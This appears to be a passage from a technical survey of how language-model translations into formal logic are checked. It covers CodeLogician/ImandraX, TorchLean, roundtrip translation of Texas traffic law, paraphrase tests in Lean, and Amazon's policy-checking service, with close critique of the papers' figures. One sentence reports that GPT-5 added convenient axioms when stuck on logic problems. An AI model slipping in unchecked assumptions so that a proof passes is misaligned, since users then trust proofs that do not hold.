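Suppose a user claims that a premium customer always gets a larger discount than a standard customer whose order is the same size. ImandraX can prove this, because the premium customer gets 20 rather than 10 on large orders and 10 rather than 0 on small ones. Without the condition that the orders are the same size, the claim is false, and ImandraX would return a counterexample, such as a premium order of 50 and a standard order of 200, which both get 10. The user can run the function on those values straight away, because the counterexample is in the same language as the program.

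ImandraX can also divide all possible inputs into regions in which the program behaves the same way:

| Customer | Amount | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 or less | 0 |
| Standard | 101 or more | 10 |
| Premium | 100 or less | 10 |
| Premium | 101 or more | 20 |

This helps when nobody has thought of a claim to prove. A shop owner who knows no OCaml could read the table and notice a wrong threshold. Larger programs can have too many regions to read, so users can restrict the analysis to certain inputs or tell ImandraX not to look inside a helper function.

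In a more realistic example, Lin and colleagues analysed the London Stock Exchange's trading fees and found six regions. One boundary comes from a minimum charge of 11p. At a rate of 0.45 basis points (hundredths of a per cent), the minimum applies to trades below £2,444.44. They write that the effective rate for a £1,000 trade is 11 basis points, 24 times the stated rate. But 11p on £1,000 is 1.1 basis points, about 2.4 times the stated rate. The boundary is correct, but the tenfold error in the explanation is easy to miss because ImandraX does not check the explanation.

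### Functions without a definition

Programs often call library functions whose code the model can't translate. CodeLogician declares such a function opaque, so the IML text gives its type but not its definition. A proof then has to hold whatever the function returns. This is more cautious than using a placeholder that does nothing, as PastaLean does for unsupported libraries.

A user or a model can add axioms about an opaque function, for instance that `roll ()`, which throws a die, returns a number from 1 to 6. These axioms appear in the IML text, and CodeLogician's server labels each file by whether its translation still contains opaque functions. But ImandraX does not check whether an axiom holds for the real library. GPT-5 added convenient axioms when it got stuck on logic problems, so a user should read the axioms before relying on a proof.

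Making a function opaque also adds an assumption that no axiom states, because an IML function always returns the same result for the same input. Lin and colleagues suggest making random-number generators opaque and write that reasoning about them remains sound. But if a game calls `roll ()` twice to throw two dice, ImandraX can prove that every throw is a double. To avoid this, the translation has to give each call a different input, such as a seed that changes after every throw.

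### Testing the translation against the Python

ImandraX reasons only about the IML text, while the user runs the Python. Lin and colleagues describe the two as functionally equivalent at the chosen level of detail, but they have no proof of this, and a language model wrote the translation. The model could fix a bug while translating, as models did with false reasoning steps in FaithformBench. It could also choose a type that is too narrow. If the Python shop accepts an order of 100.50, that order belongs to none of the four regions, because the IML version allows only whole numbers.

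A user can test the translation by running the counterexample's input on the Python code. One example concerns stock-exchange orders that expire at a set time. An order whose expiry time falls during an auction should stay valid until the auction has matched its orders. The Python code therefore moves the expiry to one tick after the auction's scheduled end. A separate feature delays the end of the auction if some orders remain unmatched.

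ImandraX found that these two features conflict. Suppose the auction should end at time 2700, the order expires at 2700 and the delay is one tick. At 2700 the auction waits. At 2701 the order expires and the auction ends. The Python handles the expiry first, so the order misses the auction. Stepping through the printed Python from the same starting point gives the same result, which shows that the translation preserved this behaviour. (The bug is in Imandra's own extended version of the published rules, not in the exchange's software.)

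Another counterexample does not work on the printed Python, a program that calculates what each party owes after a series of payments. The counterexample is a payment of −10,834 from a party with an empty name to itself. The Python rejects negative payments and payments to oneself, so the calculation would never start. Even without those checks, the Python would record both sides of the payment under the same name and get a total of 0, where Lin and colleagues get 21,668. Running the Python on this input exposes the mismatch in seconds. The model may have dropped the checks while translating, or the paper may print a different version of the program.

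A proof gives the user no input to try, so a bug that the model fixed while translating could go unnoticed. CodeLogician reduces this risk by generating tests. It takes a sample input from each region, records the IML result and writes a Python test that expects the same result. But the regions come from the translation, so the samples may miss a boundary that the translation got wrong. The paper's two printed tests for standard customers use amounts of 0 and 101. Suppose the original Python gave the larger discount from 100 upwards, and the model wrote `> 100` instead of `>= 100`. Both tests would pass. Only an order of exactly 100 would reveal the mistake, and testing both sides of every boundary would include that amount.

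The IML model and the Python code also use different number types. Lin and colleagues proved that traders with a zero rate and no minimum charge pay exactly nothing, and they write that this rules out accidental charges from floating-point errors. But the theorem is about IML's `real` numbers, which are exact, so it doesn't establish this for the Python. The conclusion is probably still true there, since multiplying by zero also gives zero in floating point.

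### Imandra's benchmark

Lin and colleagues all work for Imandra, which sells CodeLogician, and they designed the benchmark that they use to evaluate it. They wrote 50 Python programs based on real systems, such as a warehouse controller and a reactor safety system, with three questions about each. Five language models answered by reading the code: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok Code Fast 1. Four smaller models then scored the answers from 0 to 1 by comparing them with CodeLogician's:

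| What the judges scored | Average |
|---|---|
| Estimate of the number of cases | 0.19 |
| Share of the cases covered | 0.49 |
| Unusual cases found | 0.60 |
| Exactness of the conditions | 0.61 |
| Correctness of the conclusion | 0.64 |
| Boundaries between cases | 0.70 |
| Order of branches and exceptions | 0.75 |

The models' overall averages ranged from 0.53 to 0.60, with Claude Opus 4.5 highest. Lin and colleagues conclude that CodeLogician closes a gap of more than 40 percentage points, but it gets a perfect score only because its own answers are the answer key. The benchmark does not score the translation from Python into IML, so a translation error would make the key wrong and lower the score of a model that analysed the Python correctly.

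The lowest score also depends on how one reads the question. One question is how many distinct routing scenarios a shipping program has for sea transport during geopolitical tensions. CodeLogician's answer is 117, the number of regions. The models answered 3, 14, 15, 15 and 60. Three levels of tension and five kinds of weather make 15 combinations, so 15 is a reasonable answer when the question doesn't define "scenario". The scoring formula is also harsh. An estimate off by one scores 0.5, and the estimates of 3 and 60 score 0.13 and 0.15, although 60 is far closer to 117.

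A yes-or-no question about the same program is better evidence. The program switches to emergency routing when at least three of four conditions hold, and the question is whether valuable, urgent air cargo always triggers it. Such cargo meets two of the conditions by being valuable and urgent, and a third is that the journey takes less than 72 hours. An air journey takes at most 24 hours, so the answer is yes. ImandraX proved this, while Grok Code Fast 1 got it wrong and Claude Opus 4.5 first answered no and then corrected itself. However, the language models had no tools. A current coding agent could run the program on thousands of inputs, but the benchmark does not include that comparison.

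### TorchLean: a shared graph for running and proving

TorchLean verifies neural networks themselves rather than a model's written reasoning. For instance, it can prove that no small change to an image will alter a classifier's answer. It is relevant here because its developers explain in unusual detail what is needed for a network to have the same meaning when it is run and in proofs about it.

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) note in *TorchLean* that developers usually train a network in PyTorch, a Python library, and then export it to another format for a verification tool. If the export changes the network, the tool's proof applies to a different network from the one people run.

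TorchLean represents a network as a computation graph, a list of operations in which each entry uses only earlier results. Every operation has one definition in Lean. The program that runs the network follows the same graph that the theorems are about.

A small network with two inputs shows how this works. It calculates y = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers alone. Let W = (2, −3) and b = 1, and let each input be any number from 0 to 1:

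| Entry in the graph | Value at x = (0.5, 1) | Bounds for all allowed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| x | (0.5, 1) | each from 0 to 1 |
| z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 | −1 | from −2 to 3 |
| y = ReLU(z) | 0 | from 0 to 3 |

The middle column shows an ordinary run. In the right-hand column, z has a minimum of −2, when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, and a maximum of 3, when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. ReLU then raises the lower bound to 0. A few steps of calculation are therefore enough to establish that y is at most 3 for all of the infinitely many allowed inputs.

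George and colleagues prove that such bounds are correct for any graph made of supported operations. They show that each operation's rule gives correct bounds if the bounds on its inputs are correct, and then work through the graph in order. The theorem applies only if the network is run on the same graph used to compute the bounds. If an exporter dropped the 1 in the formula for z, a separate verifier would report that y is at most 2, which is true of the exported network, but the original network returns 3 at x = (1, 0).

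Bounds of this kind can be much too wide. Suppose the graph has one more entry, y − z. Treating y and z as unrelated gives bounds of −3 and 5, but y − z is 0 when z is positive and −z when z is negative, so it always lies between 0 and 2. A method called CROWN keeps track of how y depends on z by bounding y with straight lines in z. Here y is at least z and at most 0.6z + 1.2, the line that matches ReLU at z = −2 and z = 3. Subtracting z leaves a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1.2 − 0.4z, which is never more than 2.

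On 30 test problems about networks that read handwritten digits, TorchLean's simple bounds settled none and its version of CROWN settled 6. An outside solver that also searches for the best lines found bounds that would settle 13.

### What TorchLean proves, checks and assumes

TorchLean can use an outside solver without trusting it. The solver sends its bounds as a certificate, and a checker written in Lean recalculates them from the graph. For the small network, the checker would accept a claim that y lies between 0 and 4, which is loose but true, and reject a claim that it lies between 0 and 2.

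George and colleagues label each part of the system by the kind of support it has. In simplified form:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The simple bounds contain the true values, for supported operations | Proved |
| The gradients used in training are correct in exact arithmetic, for operations whose own rules have proofs | Proved |
| Turning a program into a graph preserves its meaning, for a restricted class of programs | Proved |
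| The same for all TorchLean programs | Not yet proved |
| A solver's bounds follow from the graph | Checked by a program |
| The processor and the GPU code do what the Lean definitions say | Assumed, in some cases after testing |

Developers write programs, but the theorems are about graphs, so the step from program to graph matters. For the restricted class, the program and its graph return the same value, or fail with the same error, on every input. A general proof is harder because a TorchLean program can use either a backend that runs it directly or one that builds a graph, and the proof would have to show that no program can behave differently under the two. A separate theorem gives a graph with the same values for any single completed run. But a program that branches on its input may produce a different graph on the next run, so bounds for the first graph may not cover the second.

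A successful check is also weaker than a proof. LeanDojo's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, the project's guide to the code, explains that a certificate the checker accepts is guaranteed to be right only if there is also a theorem that the checker is sound. For a Lean proof, the kernel must also confirm that the checker accepted the certificate. George and colleagues call the six digit problems "Lean-verified", but the results are checked only in TorchLean's sense and not proved, because the checker ran on Lean's built-in floating-point numbers and the kernel has no definition of their arithmetic.

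### Floating-point arithmetic

The bound of 3 on y applies to exact arithmetic, but a real network computes with limited precision. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting first gives 1. A graphics processor that splits a long sum into parts may add the numbers in a different order each time, so the same network can return slightly different results.

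TorchLean deals with this by defining 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit in Lean, including infinities and the special value for undefined results. It also has a simpler version for proofs, which calculates each step exactly and then rounds the result. George and colleagues prove that the two versions agree on basic operations as long as no result overflows or is undefined.

No theorem connects either version to a particular chip. A chip may round very small numbers to zero, and a compiler may merge two operations into one that rounds only once. Functions such as the exponential vary more, because the floating-point standard doesn't fix their last digits. A theorem about a deployed network therefore has to include the match with the hardware as an explicit hypothesis, which the user must justify for that machine. LeanDojo's *Why Verification Matters* recommends that every theorem state what object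 was checked, what follows and which outside assumptions remain.

Exact definitions are slow to run. In one experiment by George and colleagues, a search for points where a neural controller might be unsafe took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's bit-by-bit arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long. TorchLean can also use the computer's own arithmetic, which is fast but again relies on the hardware assumption.

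### The work behind each operation

Every new operation in TorchLean needs a definition, a rule for the shapes of its inputs and outputs, a gradient rule with a proof, a rule for bounds, and a decision about which number formats it supports. A language for checking written reasoning would need less for each construct, since it would have no gradients, but it would still need a definition that both the runner and the prover use.

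A shared definition can also make a theorem trivial. Language models use an operation called attention to weigh the words in their input, and FlashAttention calculates it quickly by working through the data in blocks. George and colleagues report a theorem that FlashAttention equals ordinary attention. But in their simplified listing, the Lean definition of FlashAttention ignores the blocks and calls ordinary attention, so the theorem is true by definition. They say clearly that the theorem doesn't verify any GPU code, but a reader who saw only its name would expect it to cover the block-by-block method.

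The project has since added more substantial results. By November 2026, according to LeanDojo, it had a proved limit on the rounding error in FlashAttention's block-by-block calculation. It also had a safeguard against empty theorems about gradients, which rejects any certificate that merely states that a gradient rule equals itself.

TorchLean can now also import networks from ordinary Python. A fixed program records the operations and checks the structure and types of the resulting graph. LeanDojo warns that these checks don't prove that the graph matches the Python, so users have to trust or test the import, as CodeLogician users do with IML. Writing the network directly in TorchLean avoids the import but gives up much of PyTorch's speed and its far larger choice of operations.

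## Translating back and forth: agreement without a shared language

Comparing a theorem and a program generated from the same intermediate text cannot reveal a misreading of the original English. The main alternative is to have models translate the English more than once, without a shared intermediate text, and compare the results.

### Code, description and annotations

Sun, Sheng, Padon and Barrett built an early system of this kind, Clover, in 2023. It compares a function's code, English description and formal annotations, which are conditions on the function's inputs and outputs, like PastaLean's contracts. A verifier tests whether the code satisfies the annotations. For the other comparisons, Clover gives a language model only one of the three texts, has it write another, and tests whether the result matches the existing version.

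Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, but its annotation requires only that the result is at least as large as every item. A function that returns the largest item plus 1 would satisfy that annotation. A model that writes a new annotation from the function's description would probably also require the result to be in the list, and comparing the two annotations would then reveal the missing requirement.

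On a set of textbook exercises, Clover accepted up to 87 per cent of the correct examples and none of the deliberately faulty ones. Later systems have applied the idea to rules and policies, which have no code to run.

### A traffic rule, there and back

In April 2026 Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett tested a roundtrip method on Texas law. It has four steps:

1. Formalising. A model translates the rule into SMT-LIB, which gives the original formula.
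2. Back-translation. A model turns that formula into English without seeing the rule.
3. Re-formalising. A model translates the new English into SMT-LIB, which gives the return formula.
4. Comparison. Z3 looks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other is false. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.

One rule that passed says that after stopping at a stop sign, a driver must yield to any vehicle that has entered the intersection from another road or is close enough to be an immediate hazard. The back-translation replaced "yield" with a ban on entering the intersection in those situations, which means the same thing.

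A rule about fire hoses failed. In simplified wording, the four texts were:

| Text | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule | Nobody may drive over an unprotected fire hose on a street without consent from the fire official in command |
| Original formula | If there is a fire hose on the roadway and the driver has no consent, the vehicle is not on that roadway |
| Back-translation | Nobody may drive over a fire hose on a roadway without the fire department's consent |
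| Return formula | If there is a fire hose on the roadway and the driver has no consent, the vehicle is stopped |

A vehicle standing still on the roadway satisfies the return formula but violates the original one, so the formulas are not equivalent. A model then received all four texts, checked the translation steps in order and identified re-formalising as the first that had gone wrong. Prompted again to fix only that problem, the model replaced "stopped" with "not on that roadway", and the rule passed.

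The repaired formulas agree, but both are wrong. The original formula omitted the word "unprotected" and changed a ban on driving over the hose into a ban on being anywhere on the road. A driver who legally passes a hose lying along the kerb would therefore violate both formulas.

### Which errors a round trip exposes

The fire-hose error survived because the method compares the original formula only with a formula derived from it. If back-translation and re-formalising both preserve the meaning, the return formula is equivalent to the original, even if the original is wrong. A mismatch therefore means that one of those two steps changed the meaning. An error in the original formula shows up only if a later step happens to undo it, for instance when the model turns an odd formula into a more sensible English rule.

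Translating the rule twice from the original English would avoid this weakness, because either translation could keep "unprotected" even if the other dropped it. But a round trip produces an English version of the formula that a person can compare with the rule.

Agreement is weaker evidence after a repair. In the fire-hose case, the diagnosing model had been given the original formula, and its diagnosis included an instruction for the repairing model to use that formula's condition, "not on that roadway", so the return formula was no longer a separate reading of the English.

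### Results on Texas law

The team tested rules from the Texas Transportation Code and the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They compared diagnosed repair with no repair and with repair of a randomly chosen step, allowing up to three rounds. On 150 traffic rules, the numbers that passed were:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 67 (45%) | 92 (61%) |
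| Repair of a random step | 100 (67%) | 118 (79%) |
| Repair of the diagnosed step | 128 (85%) | 124 (83%) |

For Claude, the diagnosis clearly helped. Diagnosed repair fixed 35 rules that random repair missed and missed 7 that random repair fixed, using about 9 per cent more model calls. For GPT-5.2, the counts were 15 and 9, and diagnosed repair used nearly twice as many calls, so its advantage could be due to chance or to the extra attempts.

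GPT-5.2 attributed the mismatch to the formalising step in 83 per cent of its diagnoses. Amrollahi and colleagues suspect it may favour the step it checks first. A formalising error alone also can't make the two formulas differ. Repairing that step may still help because the system then repeats the later steps, and the two formulas may then match.

After three rounds, 22 of Claude's rules still failed. In about 14 of them, the formal vocabulary had no term for something in the rule, such as the ends of a safety zone. A missing term can make both translations drop the same condition. The method needs no shared text, but both formulas have to use the same vocabulary, or Z3 could not treat `stopped` as having the same meaning in each. So the team prepared a list of 186 functions and predicates in advance, which took considerable manual work.

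*NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports the same main obstacle for driving law. Its system has several generators translate a rule into a logic of events over time. It then uses the differences between their formulas to guide them towards one answer. Before testing the system on existing benchmarks, the developers removed 48 per cent of the data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies.

### Measuring drift without human labels

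Nobody had labelled the Texas formulas as right or wrong, so the team used a small language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, to compare each rule with its back-translation. They counted a pair as drift if the small model labelled the two sentences unrelated or contradictory. Across both codes and both models, drift was 1.4 to 2.5 times as common among rules that failed the roundtrip check as among rules that passed.

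On the traffic rules, Claude's results showed drift in 3 of the 22 failing rules and 12 of the 128 passing ones, too small a difference to rule out chance. GPT-5.2's results showed drift in 9 of 26 failing rules and 17 of 124 passing ones, which is better evidence that drift is more common among failing rules.

A back-translation that matches the rule is some evidence that the formula is right, because the model wrote it from the formula alone. But both measures depend on the back-translation, so a bad one can cause a mismatch between the formulas and also count as drift, even when the original formula is right. The method therefore creates part of the association, and the ratio does not show how much more often failing formulas are wrong.

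The drift labels contain errors too. The model wrongly flagged the stop-sign rule as a contradiction because "yield" and "must not enter" look different. But when the team inspected a handful of flagged rules that had passed, most had changed meaning. One rule exempts drivers from certain duties while another vehicle overtakes them, if passing on the right is permitted. Its back-translation turned the exemption into an obligation, imposing those duties on drivers when the overtaking vehicle is not on the right, yet the formulas agreed.

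### Provable equivalence in Lean

Z3 compared each pair of traffic formulas in under a second. Lean statements can involve any mathematics, and no program can always decide whether two of them are equivalent. In a common test called BEq, a prover assumes one statement and tries to derive the other, then does the same in the opposite direction. If both proofs succeed, the statements are provably equivalent.

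Two statements can each be provable from the other and still differ in meaning. In the earlier worked example, the theorem about averages over the natural numbers and the one over the rational numbers are both true, so a strong prover could assume either one, ignore it and prove the other from scratch. By that standard, any two proved theorems are equivalent. A useful checker therefore restricts the prover to simple steps, so that it usually has to use the statement it was given.

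The restriction also makes the checker miss real equivalences. Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026) give an example in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, where they used a version of the checker called BEq+. The original claim is that an equation has infinitely many solutions among the quaternions, an extension of the complex numbers. It was written in Lean both as a statement that the set of solutions is infinite and as a statement that every natural number can be assigned a different solution. The two statements are equivalent, but BEq+ found no proof of this.

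A failed search therefore doesn't show whether two statements differ. Showing that they do requires a case in which one holds and the other doesn't, such as the stopped vehicle that Z3 found.

### Changing only the wording

Feng, Lou and Sharma tested how much a translation depends on the wording of the English. They wrote 60 fixed rules for rephrasing a theorem without changing its meaning, such as replacing "if … then" with "whenever" or "abelian group" with "commutative group". They applied the rules to 185 undergraduate theorems and 244 olympiad-style problems, leaving all formulas unchanged. Four OpenAI models and three small specialised systems translated both wordings. The OpenAI models gave identical answers every time they received identical requests, so random variation is unlikely to explain the differences between the translations of the two wordings.

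The study reports that the two translations were equivalent in only 19 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the problems. These figures conflict with the paper's compilation results, because a pair counts as equivalent only if both translations compile, and for the OpenAI models both compiled in only 7 to 21 per cent of pairs. The study therefore gives no reliable rate of equivalence, though it shows what kinds of change occur.

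Most mismatches came from code that did not compile. For the theorem "if |G| = 132 then G is not simple", OpenAI's o1 used the correct library name, `IsSimpleGroup`. When the wording changed to "|G| = 132 implies G is not simple", it wrote `SimpleGroup`, which does not exist. An agreement check would count this as a disagreement, even though the model had not misread the theorem. When both translations compiled, they were usually almost identical.

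Another of the published examples is about the whole numbers modulo n, for n > 1. The theorem is that they do not form a group under multiplication, which would require every element to have an inverse. When "Prove that" became "We show that", OpenAI's o3 changed its translation:

```lean
-- after "Prove that"
¬ Nonempty (Group (ZMod n))

-- after "We show that"
∃ a : ZMod n, ∀ b, a * b ≠ 1
```

The `Group` version is false. In Lean it means that no operation makes these n elements into a group, but addition does. The version after "We show that" means that some element has no inverse. This is true because 0 has none, which is also why the theorem holds. The new wording happened to produce the better translation, but Feng, Lou and Sharma count that translation as too weak. They count the `Group` version as correct because it is equivalent to the benchmark's reference answer. The reference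 answer is therefore false too, like many that an earlier audit found in ProofNet.

### Amazon's repeated translation

Amazon's cloud division uses separate translations in a public service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the service works. An earlier version, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), has the same title.

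A language model first translates the policy into logical rules, which the company's experts can inspect and correct. Three language models then separately translate each of the chatbot's answers into premises and a conclusion. A solver works out how many of the translations support each claim, and by default all three must. The solver then tests whether the conclusion follows from the policy and the premises.

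In the paper's example, a senior citizen with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot answers that this is not enough. The ordinary senior price is $35.75 including tax. But the policy lets visitors buy $1 credits for 60 cents each, and buying 15 of them lowers the total to $35.34, even though using credits reduces the discount. The solver found this case, while Claude Opus 4.1 had accepted the chatbot's answer.

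An and colleagues compared one translation with three on 1,689 answers to questions about written policies:

| Result | One translation | Three that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers approved (recall) | 317 of 1,131 (28.0%) | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) |
| Other answers wrongly approved | 27 of 558 (4.8%) | 10 of 558 (1.8%) |
| Wrong answers among those approved | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| Soundness, as Amazon defines it | 98.4% | 99.4% |

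Amazon calculates soundness by dividing the number of wrong approvals by all 1,689 answers, including the many that the service did not approve, and subtracting the result from 100 per cent. A service that approved nothing would therefore score 100 per cent. For a user who sees an approved answer, the error rate among approvals is more relevant, and it is 5.6 per cent, or about one in 18.

Requiring agreement cut wrong approvals by 63 per cent, but it also cut correct ones by 47 per cent. If the translations' errors were independent and caused all the wrong approvals, agreement should have removed far more of them, as in the earlier calculation. Some of the remaining errors are probably common to all three translations. For example, all three rely on the same formal policy, so a mistake in it affects them all. Some of the benchmark's labels may also be wrong.

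An and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge the answers directly, with extra time to reason. It approved 55 per cent of the valid answers, far more than Amazon's service did, and 7.3 per cent of its approvals were wrong, a slightly higher share. But Amazon's service can show which policy rules support an approval, or give a case in which the answer would be wrong.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) addresses errors that two language models can share by using a fixed linguistic analysis instead of a second model. The analysis derives possible readings of a sentence, and the system certifies a model's formula if it is equivalent to at least one of them. For example, "Every guard watches a door" can mean that all the guards watch the same door or that each watches some door. The system would certify a formula for either reading, including the one the writer did not intend.

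### Choosing a formula that is strong enough

Equivalence can also be the wrong thing to ask for. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, a paper from Amazon's cloud division, discuss the rule that "all requests to the payment service must be authenticated". Models might translate "authenticated" in several ways:

- Both sides present certificates, and the request carries a signed token for payments.
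- Both sides present certificates.
- The request carries any valid credential.

Each version is stricter than the one below it, so no two are equivalent. A vote would choose the most common version, even if it were too weak for a service that handles card payments.

Acar and Goldweber choose a formula according to its use. A company enforcing a rule needs a formula at least as strict as the rule, so that it blocks everything the rule forbids, while a customer relying on the rule needs one no stricter than the rule, so that the customer counts only on what the rule guarantees.

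A solver sorts the candidate formulas by strictness. The search for one to enforce starts from a strict candidate that a language model judges sufficient. The model then judges whether the extra cases allowed by the next, looser candidate would still satisfy the rule. A wrong no is inconvenient because the company enforces a stricter formula than it needs, but only a wrong yes can let a violation through. Acar and Goldweber proved in Lean that the search is safe if every yes is right, but whether every yes is right depends on how the model reads the English.

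Experts judged the results on 20 security rules. The method never chose an unsafe formula, while a majority vote among equivalent translations chose one in 5 cases. When the same model judged each candidate as a whole, without the ordering, it chose an unsafe formula in 5 cases and rejected every candidate in another 6. Twenty cases are too few to show that failures are rare. In a further 152 cases, a model flagged suspicious choices, and people who inspected them confirmed that 3 of the chosen formulas were too weak. Nobody inspected the unflagged choices, so there may have been more.
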